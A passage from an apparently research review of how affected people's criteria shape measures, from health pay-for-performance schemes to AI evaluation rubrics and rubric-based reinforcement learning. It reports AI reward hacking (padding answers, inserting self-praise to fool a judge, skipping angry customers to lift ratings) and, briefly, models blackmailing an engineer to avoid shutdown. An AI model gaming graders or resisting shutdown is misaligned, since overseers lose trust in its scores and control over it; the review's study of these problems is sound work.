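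The patients supplied a criterion that experts had missed for years despite seeing such patients all the time. They could do this without designing the questionnaire or knowing any statistics, but they needed to know what the disease was like and have enough influence for the specialists to act on that knowledge.

Fatigue also passes the other test for a useful addition, because a company would find it hard to fake. In a well-run trial, neither the patients who fill in the questionnaire nor the staff who treat them know who is receiving the new drug. A general practice that records its own results lacks this protection. The case is evidence about completeness, not gaming, since nobody has tested whether adding fatigue made companies less likely to present their drugs in a flattering way.

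Roland and Dudley recommend that pay-for-performance schemes include outcomes relevant to patients' priorities and that payers involve clinicians in the design. These recommendations address different problems. Clinicians can say whether a measure is fair and workable, but the British and Dutch schemes suggest that they will not always raise what patients find most lacking.

### Comparing schemes that differ in everything

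| Arrangement | Who chose the measures | Formula | Evidence of gaming | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospital targets | Central government | Penalty points, public stars and a risk of dismissal | False waiting lists; cancelled operations | Audits, spot checks, staff surveys and recorded times |
| Quality and Outcomes Framework | Doctors' union and the health service; later with advice from NICE | Points between two thresholds, worth up to 25% on top of basic income | Some wrongly excluded patients | Statistical studies of exclusions |
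| Medicare's earlier programmes | Medicare set the list; practices chose whether to count the patient survey | Payment raised or lowered by an overall score | High scorers likelier to count the survey | Published results for practices that did not count it |
| Dutch scheme | GPs, with two insurers | Bonus of 5% to 10% of income, relative to other practices | Practices mentioned gaming | Interviews |

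The amount of gaming researchers found is a poor basis for ranking these arrangements. English auditors examined hospital records, while the Dutch evidence comes from what practices chose to tell an interviewer. English chief executives could also lose their jobs, whereas Dutch practices risked only a modest bonus. If the Dutch GPs gamed less, the lower stakes might explain it just as well as their role in designing the scheme.

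These differences result partly from participation. People who help to design a scheme tend to ask for a gentler formula, and the Dutch scheme had no penalties. Participation might therefore reduce gaming by lowering the pressure on people, even if it doesn't improve their motives. A payer could get the same benefit by lowering the stakes without consulting anyone, though it might never think to.

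The two are hard to separate even within one country, such as New Zealand. In 2016, while the emergency target was still in force, its health ministry introduced six measures it had designed with clinicians, analysts and managers. Sharma and Jones (2025), who led the work, describe it in *The New Zealand System Level Measures Programme*. They deliberately chose measures that no single organisation could honestly improve alone, such as the number of days people spent in hospital after an emergency admission. Local groups of hospital and primary care leaders set their own yearly goals, which the ministry had to approve.

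The stakes were much lower than for the emergency target. The ministry did not publish the results. Organisations that managed primary care received a quarter of their incentive money at the start of the year and another half once the ministry had approved their local plan. Only the last quarter depended on results, and part of that was tied to two of the old national targets. Sharma and Jones report varied success, which they blame partly on a lack of support from the ministry's leaders. They do not measure gaming under the new programme. Even if there was less gaming than under the emergency target, nobody could tell whether the joint design, the unpublished results or the weaker link between money and results was responsible.

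Hamblin and Shuker (2020) are more hopeful in *Beyond Targets*. Responding to evidence of gaming in New Zealand's emergency departments, they argue that tight central targets reflect a lack of trust in professionals and may make that distrust worse. They want patients, local providers and central agencies to agree on local responses to broad national goals. The proposal is reasonable, but the programme closest to it had mixed results.

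Reviews of many schemes can average out some local differences, but not all. Van Herck and colleagues reviewed 128 studies of pay for performance published between 1990 and 2009. Schemes typically improved care by about 5%, but results varied widely. Effects seemed larger, at more than 10%, in studies reporting that stakeholders helped choose and define the targets, and the reviewers recommend involving them.

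The evidence for that recommendation is thin. The reviewers cite four studies for the larger effects and describe the findings on high levels of involvement as mixed. One of the four appears on both lists. Only nine of the 128 studies were randomised, and schemes that involved stakeholders may also have had better communication, larger payments or more room for improvement at the start. In any case, both supporters and critics of participation predict larger effects on the rewarded measures.

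Only three of the 128 studies measured gaming specifically. Van Herck and colleagues found few signs of it, but they add that nobody knows how much misreporting and selective exclusion would occur without payment for performance. A comparison that keeps the payer, the period and the measure the same is more informative. Roberts and colleagues knew the survey results of every practice in the group, including practices that had chosen not to have their pay depend on those results, so they could show that practices chose measures that made them look good.

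## Do affected people's criteria make AI evaluations more complete?

Arthritis specialists left fatigue out of their trials until patients told them how much it mattered. AI evaluations can have similar gaps. Blind people hold a guide cane diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Someone who uses one may notice that the handle is wrong in an AI-generated picture that looks plausible to another evaluator.

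### From a workshop to a rubric

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from neighbouring Kerala. Most of the researchers were at Microsoft Research, and some belonged to these communities. The researchers chose two objects for each group and recruited participants largely through their own networks. The UK group discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille.

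In hour-long online workshops, the researchers presented 10 or 16 images of each object, some real and some AI-generated, with spoken descriptions for blind participants. Participants said whether each image could represent the object to the general public, and why. They then listed the criteria that mattered most.

The researchers turned these comments into yes/no criteria. Under the rubric, a guide cane must be shaped like a stick about five feet long, with white sections and a tip at the bottom. It must not be deformed, have a curved handle, look like a wooden walking stick or have stripes like a candy cane. Participants did not want the guide cane confused with a walking stick because the people who use walking sticks are mostly sighted.

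The researchers also dropped criteria that seemed less essential or on which participants disagreed, such as whether a cane may have red reflective tape. They counted an image as appropriate only if it met every remaining criterion, so a cane that meets six of the seven fails just like one that meets none.

When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority view for over 80% of the images. This is a weak test, because the researchers had used the same judgements to write the rubrics. There was also no single community view to match, since participants disagreed on a third of the images.

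### Knowledge and preference

To find out what the participants had added, Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the Kasavu saree, a white garment with a gold border, was much like the community's. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a visual display, which is no use to a blind person. Its rubric for the Mridangam, a South Indian drum, left out the black circular membrane that gives the drum its tone.

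Newer models may know more about braille notetakers, so this advantage of asking people could shrink. But participants also expressed preferences, which better knowledge can't replace. Real notetakers have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, so a picture of either would be equally accurate. Participants consistently preferred pictures with a braille keyboard, which emphasises touch and fits their campaigns for investment in accessible technology.

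Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest that an AI model could stand in for stakeholders when evaluators have trouble reaching them. They add that learning about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to people. GPT-4o's mistake about the notetaker is another reason to be cautious about using a model in place of stakeholders.

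Some things people care about can't be judged by grading a system's outputs. Holmes and colleagues use the example of a rail company considering an AI system for ranking job applicants. Its stakeholders ask whether the system would save staff time or create rework, and whether it would shift liability onto frontline workers. Grading the system's rankings would answer neither question, so an evaluator would have to watch people use it. The researchers present this only as an illustration and did not carry out the evaluation.

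### Whether an AI judge can apply the criteria

A developer who wants to score thousands of images needs a judge model to apply the rubric. Johnson and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the judge on 50 new AI-generated images of each object and compared its judgments with those of a researcher who had led the workshops. The two agreed on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the object. Community members did not rate the new images, so these figures measure agreement with the community only indirectly, through one researcher's reading of the rubric.

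The figures also make the judge look better than it was. Most of the images were bad, so a judge that rejected every image would have scored well too.

| Object | Accepted by the researcher | Accepted by GPT-4o | Agreement between them | Agreement if a judge rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
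| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o did better than this crude rule only for the guide cane. The researcher had rejected about three quarters of the notetaker images that GPT-4o accepted.

The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the criterion. It agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time on whether braille was valid and 43% on the shape of the boat's stern. Many of the criteria it handled badly were highly important to participants. A developer who relied on this judge would be applying a laxer standard than the community's criteria set. The researchers had not tried to improve the judge, and a newer model or clearer wording might help.

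### Ratings in place of a list

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a way to evaluate images without written criteria. Its researchers, several of them also at Microsoft, worked with two Kenyan organisations, one for people with vision impairments and one for people of short stature, and with an American organisation for people with dwarfism. Each organisation signed a contract that included financial support for three to four months of work, and collected 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to appear. The organisation for people with vision impairments consulted more than 50 people.

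One leader from each organisation then rated AI-generated images from 1 to 5. The researchers aimed for 300 ratings per organisation and trained a separate model, called a community scorer, to predict each leader's ratings.

On new images, the correlations between the scorers' and the leaders' rankings were 0.22, 0.35 and 0.50, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Leaving ties aside, 0.50 means that the scorer put 75% of pairs of images in the same order as the leader, and 0.22 means 61%. The scorers clearly beat the same model without the training. They also did better than the best ready-made metric, which reached 0.15, 0.20 and 0.34, but these differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

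Using an overall rating changes the incentive formula as well as the measure. The leader of the Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments would give a high rating to a respectful picture of a learner using a braille device in an inclusive classroom, even if the device was drawn imperfectly. Under the British rubric for the notetaker, an image fails if one feature is wrong. The two groups might therefore get opposite results even if they agree about what a good device looks like.

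Ratings have disadvantages too. A rubric shows developers which criterion an image failed, but a scorer gives only a number. Relying on one leader also hides disagreement within the community, although the leaders had spent months building a consensus. When one leader rated some images again six months later, the new ratings matched the earlier ones only moderately, partly because the leader now noticed faults such as a blindfold on a blind person.

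### Participation without authority

Critics doubt that projects like these give communities much power. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that efforts to diversify AI benchmarks are largely lip service, because the people included can't set the field's values and direction. In their view, evaluators use a community's knowledge when it fits their existing methods but leave out its standards of success. They also note that many people who write and label test data have low, unstable pay and follow instructions so strict that their labels tend to reflect the client's views.

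Some of this applies to the image rubrics, since the participants did not decide what to do about the red tape, choose the all-or-nothing rule or own the result. Johnson and colleagues say they consulted people in one-off workshops and did not make them full collaborators. They paid British participants £75 and Indian participants 500 rupees, which was worth less than a tenth as much at the exchange rate, though living costs in India are lower. They also warn that participants in this kind of work may never see better images as a result.

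They reply that a long collaboration takes more of people's time and could be too great a burden for communities as well as companies. The community scorers show that deeper collaboration is possible, at least with three organisations. Even there, the researchers designed the method and removed the most offensive images before the leaders saw them. This spared the leaders some distress, but the scorers may not recognise such images as a result.

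A measure can be useful even if participants lack authority over it. The British participants had little control over their rubric, but it still avoided the mistake about the visual display. Control matters most when participants disagree, because whoever settles the disagreement decides which criteria count. Dropping every contested criterion can remove what a minority cares about, even though it looks neutral. Johnson and colleagues accept that their approach risks repeating dominant views. They suggest that participants could discuss their differences further, or that evaluators could accept more than one right answer.

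### Journalists and doctors as authors

Professionals often write criteria for AI systems that they use themselves. In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) held a day-long workshop with 23 people from American journalism, including reporters, engineers, managers and academics. The participants mainly added context. They said that a summary for readers has to be engaging and the right length, while bias and the attribution of sources matter more in a summary that a reporter uses for research. A developer who tests "summarisation" with a single score would miss this difference.

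Participants found it harder to agree on a test. Accuracy can matter less in a tool that only the newsroom uses, and publishing quickly can conflict with checking facts. Several groups asked who counts as an expert, and suggested editors, lawyers or the audience. Many participants therefore preferred a "cookbook" that newsrooms could adapt, rather than one benchmark for the whole industry, and the researchers built a prototype of the cookbook. Readers, who are affected by the results, did not take part as a group.

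The largest project of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. In an example from *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), an emergency physician asks about new guidance on cardiac arrest, and two of the criteria are worth 10 and 8 points. If those were the only criteria, an answer that met just the first would earn 10 of 18 points, or 56%.

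The physicians set these weights by judgement. *GAPS* (2025) criticises the lack of a transparent reason for weighting one point more than another, and proposes deriving criteria automatically from medical guidelines. That would make the weights easier to defend, but guidelines may not cover everything patients value, such as an answer they can understand when they are frightened.

Other evaluators now use the physicians' criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied HealthBench criteria to 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 85% of the criteria it used were each written for a single conversation, and 30% described content to avoid.

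HealthBench's developers also had physicians grade answers against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 of these cases, most of which had two graders, and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people doing so at random at that rate would disagree in only about 35% of cases. Disagreement was more common when the conversation lacked important information, but no more common when the medical question itself was uncertain. Adding the missing information to test cases might therefore reduce disagreement a little, though its absence explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

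Experts may find it easier to agree on what belongs in a rubric than on whether an answer meets it. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning in fields such as law, experts wrote weighted criteria and agreed 93.9% of the time on whether rubrics were valid. But experts can all miss the same thing, as the arthritis specialists did.

### Doctors are not patients

Doctors who write criteria for health chatbots are sometimes writing for users like themselves and sometimes for other people. In the cardiac arrest example, the user is a physician, so a physician writing the criteria knows what that user needs. When the user is a worried parent, the physician knows which advice is safe but may not know which sentence the parent will misread.

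The same is true of tools that doctors use. For *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), twenty clinicians wrote criteria for Hyperscribe, an AI system that drafts clinical notes. They wanted accurate, concise notes that summarise a visit instead of transcribing it. The median case took 18 minutes, and at that speed, covering 5,000 cases once would take 1,500 hours. Some kinds of clinical reasoning also proved hard to turn into criteria. Patients also have an interest in these notes, and might notice if a concise version left out the concern that brought them to the clinic.

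*PatientAgentBench* (2026) covers AI systems that deal with patients directly. Its criteria for safety and for judging urgency are based on rules that clinicians developed. These criteria give the minimum score to any system that misses the symptoms of an emergency, and it is reasonable for clinicians to set that part of the scoring. The benchmark also grades empathy and respect for patients' preferences, which patients are better placed than doctors to define.

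HealthBench can still be a good test of medical quality, and its criteria cover far more than a multiple-choice exam could. But it shows what professionals add to an evaluation, and a developer who cites its 262 physicians has not shown that patients would find the criteria complete.

### An open call for criteria

For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) invited researchers, organisations and other experts to propose measures of how chatbots affect people, and also adapted existing benchmarks. An AI model drafted metrics from this material, and the project's own experts revised, merged or removed them. This produced 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks. Nearly half came from three existing sources: KORA, which covers risks to children, a Stanford list of possible harms, and a collection of tests called Weval.

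The researchers then used an AI model to simulate a user in conversations of up to six turns with each of ten chatbots, and used a judge model to check whether the behaviour described by the metric occurred. The chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour only 16.3% of the time.

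In one of these conversations, a simulated student with a deadline asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for the thesis and outline of a psychology paper, and when pressed it wrote the whole essay. A rater judging only whether the chatbot did what the user wanted might have given it the top score. The experts' metrics also cover whether a chatbot does a student's thinking for them. But many students in that position would want the essay, so the experts make the evaluation more complete by overruling the user. To justify that, they need a good argument about the user's longer-term interests.

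Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that affected communities can also propose metrics, even without technical skills. However, the submission form requires a justification that cites empirical research. A teenager who has become too attached to a chatbot may know something important about it but have no study to cite.

A long list of criteria can still be invalid. Outside experts judged that the sample conversations tested the metric properly in 20 of 33 assessments. On four metrics, several experts rated the same conversations, and pairs of experts agreed between 44% and 73% of the time. In one benchmark, on chatbots that intrude on people's planning, every chatbot failed every test of harmful behaviour, and the researchers want to check the criteria before attributing the failures to the chatbots.

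### Public input into an AI system's principles

Developers can also ask the public about the principles that underlie many criteria. The best-known early case is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, announced in 2023. Anthropic was already training models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare possible answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's, producing 1,127 statements and more than 38,000 votes.

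The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The participants had not written the bias test, so it was an independent check. But the researchers had merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so the difference may reflect both the public's views and the researchers' editing.

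In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it intends. The answers mostly matched the spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. This was consultation, because OpenAI chose which changes to accept, but people could see the outcome in a published document. A change to that document is weaker evidence than Anthropic's comparison of two trained models, because a model may not follow the new wording.

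General principles leave developers a lot to decide. Almost everyone may agree that a chatbot should be accessible to disabled people, but someone still has to work out that a braille notetaker should not need a screen.

### Coverage without a test of gaming

The rubric, scorer and ImpactBench projects tested how well a measure captures people's views, but not whether it would keep doing so once a developer tried to raise the score. Some of the journalists worried about this, fearing that technology companies would train on any test data journalists published. They felt safer using internal data, although outsiders could not then check the results.

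ImpactBench's simulated users argued and changed tactics to provoke the chatbots into failing. This tests how a chatbot behaves under pressure, but not how easily a developer could game the metric. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also could not rule out that the chatbots recognised the test and behaved differently because of it.

The community scorers came closest to a test of gaming. The researchers used them to filter new images, keeping only those with a predicted rating of at least 4, and then compared the filter's choices with the leaders' own ratings. The filter kept 69% to 90% of the images that leaders rated as good and 20% to 50% of those they rated as bad. The same model without training kept 95% to 100% of the bad ones. The scores therefore remained useful when the researchers selected for high scores, but the pressure was mild, because each request had images from only three generators,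 none of which had been trained to score well. A harder test would train a generator to raise its score and then ask the community leaders whether the images had improved.

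## Does participation prevent gaming when an AI system is trained on the criteria?

Nobody appears to have published a test of training a system on criteria that a community wrote, but researchers have trained language models on rubrics from other models and, in a few cases, from experts. In the study that examined gaming in the most detail, the trained model's scores rose, but judges who did not see the rubric thought its answers had become worse.

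### From a rubric to a reward

Most of this training uses a version of the same formula. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, multiply each criterion's weight by the answer's score on it and add up the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also handles penalties:

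reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Penalties count as positive numbers here, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

In one example, the rubric for a parent's question about a child's fever gives a weight of 3 for asking the child's age, a weight of 5 for listing the signs that call for urgent care, and a penalty of 4 for a wrong dose of medicine. The absolute values of the weights add up to 12.

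| Answer | Points | Reward | Push in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the signs and gives the right dose | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.75 | +0.26 |
| Asks the age and lists the signs, but gives a wrong dose | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| Says only "see a doctor" | 4 | 0.33 | −1.49 |
| Asks the age, lists the signs, gives the right dose and adds ten paragraphs of general advice | 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 | 1.00 | +1.31 |

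The last column follows a common training method in which the model writes several answers to the same request. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the others less likely.

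Training on this group pushes most strongly towards the longest answer, because the rubric doesn't penalize its ten paragraphs. The answer with the wrong dose also earns twice the reward of the cautious one. The cautious answer would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 8, so anyone who cares about safety has a stake in the weights as well as the list of criteria.

### What carries over from people to models

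If patients point out that padding makes an answer hard to use, and the developer adds a criterion for this that a judge model can check, padded answers lose their advantage, whether a person or a model wrote them. Participants' knowledge can therefore help against gaming by either.

Ownership has no obvious counterpart in AI training. In the training that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, the model saw only the user's request, not the rubric or any information about who wrote it. A rubric written by patients would therefore have the same effect on training as one written by a machine, if the criteria and weights were the same.

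Participation may also reduce gaming among people by making the incentives milder, as when Dutch GPs helped design a bonus scheme without penalties. The nearest equivalent for a model is to stop training sooner or keep the model closer to its original behaviour. Participants could ask for either, but a developer could also do both without consulting them.

Developers, however, are people with budgets, deadlines and competitors. They choose the judge model, decide when to stop training and select which scores to publish. Agreeing a rubric with patients might make them less willing to cut corners, or at least more embarrassed to do so. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the experiments on people have had mixed results. Ugandan school committees cooperated more after writing their own scorecards, while online workers lied more about reaching targets they had chosen themselves.

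### Telling a model what a criterion is for

A manager can explain to staff what a measure is meant to achieve, and a developer could try the same with a model. No one seems to have tested in 2025 or 2026 whether telling a model the purpose of a criterion makes it exploit the criterion less.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested a similar instruction in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, using eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something nobody wanted. In one, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and could improve its ratings by not sending it to angry customers. Telling models not to use the particular trick reduced gaming in every model except one that already rarely gamed the tasks. Gaming fell almost to zero on a sales task, but fell much less on programming tasks where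 one of the automatic tests was wrong.

A developer can only forbid tricks it already knows about. Explaining that ratings should reflect all customers might cover tricks nobody has thought of, or it might be too vague to change anything. Giving models an honest alternative to gaming also helped in some cases. When the researchers told models to skip any data-entry task they could not do, the rate of made-up answers fell below 3% for every model but one, for which it fell to 7%. The rule that lets British GPs exclude patients from an indicator has a similar purpose, though GPs can abuse it.

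Anthropic has tested explanations more directly, but on a different kind of misbehaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies models that sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. A shorter version, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, reports that the reasons in the training examples mattered more than the actions. In another Anthropic method, model spec midtraining, a model first learns from documents that discuss what a specification of its behaviour contains and why, and then from examples of that behaviour.

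These results make it plausible that explaining a criterion would help. But choosing not to blackmail someone in a story is different from passing up an easy way to raise a score, and later training on a flawed score could weaken the effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models and found that the version with further reasoning training gamed its tasks between 32% and 170% more often than the earlier version.

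### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical requests and, separately, on 19,806 science requests. Each request had its own machine-generated rubric. They ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They then checked the judges' decisions using three leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were not used in training.

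Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three checking models rejected.

With the weak judge, the share of newly gained credit that was for things none of the three stronger models could find in the answers rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% for medicine and between 19% and 28% for science, with no upward trend. Training larger versions of the model with the weak judge produced a similar rise of about 25 percentage points, so the problem was not confined to small models.

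The judges' mistakes were of three kinds. In 36% of them, a judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that named a single warning sign when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't contain. In the other 29%, it accepted something related but less exact, such as "watch him closely" in place of a specific symptom. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. Criteria writers could make the first kind less likely by putting each requirement in its own criterion.

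Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge model and could then reliably reproduce reward hacking. A flaw in the judge can therefore be enough to cause gaming, and consulting more people about the rubric would not remove that flaw.

Some of the rejections under the strong judge may be errors by the checking models. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' medical grading with human experts' grading, the strong judge scored 80.2 out of 100 for agreement, and the three checking models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The weak judge scored 76.3, only about four points lower than the strong judge, but allowed far more gaming. Average agreement with experts seems to be a poor guide to how well a judge resists gaming once a model is training against it.

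The weak judge's scores also gave the developer no reason to stop training, because they kept rising to the end, while the checking models' scores levelled off around halfway. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain (the researchers say a quarter, but their scores give 19%). With the strong judge, the final score was 0.316. The researchers say weak judges remain common partly because strong ones cost considerably more to run.

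They also looked for a warning sign that required fewer resources. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities were, the more the model had absorbed the rubric. This measure closely followed the checking models' scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked at about the same time, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

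In that test, the original model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when its instructions included the rubric, compared with 0.25 without the rubric and at most 0.38 after training with the weak judge. Much of the original shortfall came from the model not having the rubric's criteria. A developer might therefore get more from participants' criteria by putting them in the model's instructions than by training on them, although nobody checked whether the answers given with the rubric were better in ways it did not cover.

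### Higher scores and worse answers

Using a strong judge doesn't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge and from the original model on 500 requests. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

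The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7, overall and on five qualities. The researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

| Quality | Medical requests: original | Medical requests: trained | HealthBench: original | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
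| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical requests, only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. A person writing a leaflet for patients would likewise ignore brevity if the score left it out.

The judges without the rubric were not neutral, however. The researchers had instructed them to count false claims and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. They also rated conciseness and relevance before giving an overall mark. In effect, they had a second rubric that penalised what the first had ignored. The result shows that the two standards conflict, but not which one patients would prefer. Someone newly diagnosed might welcome the longer answer if the additions were true.

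### Why the answers grew

The researchers attribute this to the rubrics mostly rewarding including things. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, made up 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content, and the rest fitted neither group.

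Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore the reader. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its result on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Among answers to the same request, those that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20).

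The longer answers did not tend to contain a higher proportion of false claims (the correlation was close to zero), so they may have had more errors mainly because they contained more claims. The rating scale for factual correctness counted errors, so an answer three times as long with the same error rate would still lose marks.

These findings are all correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on a more balanced rubric, and they ran each set-up only once. As a next step, they suggest changing the weights or adding criteria about what to avoid. *RubricArmor* (2026) already describes a way to repair rubrics before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) varies the criteria during training.

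HealthBench allows a limited comparison with criteria from experts. Its physicians gave 76.1% of the weight to including something and 22.5% to avoiding something, so their criteria were more balanced but still favored inclusion. The criteria also did not capture some of the decline. On the 718 HealthBench conversations where both sets of judges had a clear preference, judges using the physicians' criteria preferred the trained model 68% of the time, while judges without them preferred the original model 57% of the time.

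This conflict is much milder than on the machine-written rubrics, and the researchers regard the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's better balance. But they used HealthBench only for testing, and the model had trained on the machine-written rubrics in both cases. The judges without a rubric did not see the physicians' criteria either, so better balance can't explain why they marked the trained model down less on HealthBench. The conversations may have been different, and the model's answers to them grew only 1.7 times longer, compared with 2.8 times on the other requests.

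Asking people what a good answer should contain would probably produce another list of things to include. Developers might learn more about what to avoid by showing participants answers from the trained model and asking what is wrong with them.

### Training on criteria from experts

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training on physicians' criteria with training on machine-written ones. They trained copies of a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, then used the physicians' criteria to test the copies on 1,000 others.

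| Source of the training rubrics | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 34.8% |
| A model that could see a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| No rubric; a judge compared each answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |

Physicians' rubrics did no better than those written by a model that had a good reference answer. But a reference answer can supply a lot of expert knowledge, so this is weak evidence that experts are unnecessary. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that machine-written rubrics miss much of the fine clinical detail in human-written ones, and the lower score without a reference answer fits that finding.

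Gunjal and colleagues did not measure gaming. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, which gave so much undeserved credit in the later study. If the trained models exploited the judge's mistakes, the scores above would not show it.

When the researchers removed the machine-written criteria about mistakes to avoid, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that foreseeing a model's likely mistakes takes human intuition and expertise. If so, doctors and patients may be most useful for criteria about mistakes to avoid, which made up only 8.6% of the weight in the rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues.

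Experts don't necessarily foresee how a model will game their criteria. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues at Meta (2025) collected thousands of expert-written rubrics for checking whether a model had followed instructions. They trained one model on these rubrics, and it then wrote the rubrics used to train the main model. Early in that training, the main model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the judge into giving it credit.

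The researchers trained a better judge on experts' decisions and added two criteria to every rubric. One was that the answer contain no odd additions, such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other was that its last sentence be complete. They say these changes fully solved the problem in their experiments, but they give only examples, not rates. The researchers thought to rule out self-praise aimed at the judge because they had watched the training go wrong. A user asked in advance what makes a good answer would be unlikely to mention it.

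*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run directly on expert-written criteria from the same project, using 402 requests with about seven criteria each. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the training data and then declined. Answer length showed no detectable trend, which is a better sign than the near-tripling in the medical study, but the run lasted only 50 steps. The requests also contained explicit instructions, often about length, which leave less room for padding than an open medical question does.

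Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, needed much less of their experts' time. Experts graded about 100 attempts to reword a search query and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. Before training, they checked that a judge using these criteria agreed with expert grades it had not seen. The reward combined the judge's score with a measure of how high the search ranked passages containing the answer, which is harder to fake than a judge's approval. This reward improved searches by up to 6% compared with simpler rewards, but the researchers did not compare how much gaming each reward produced.

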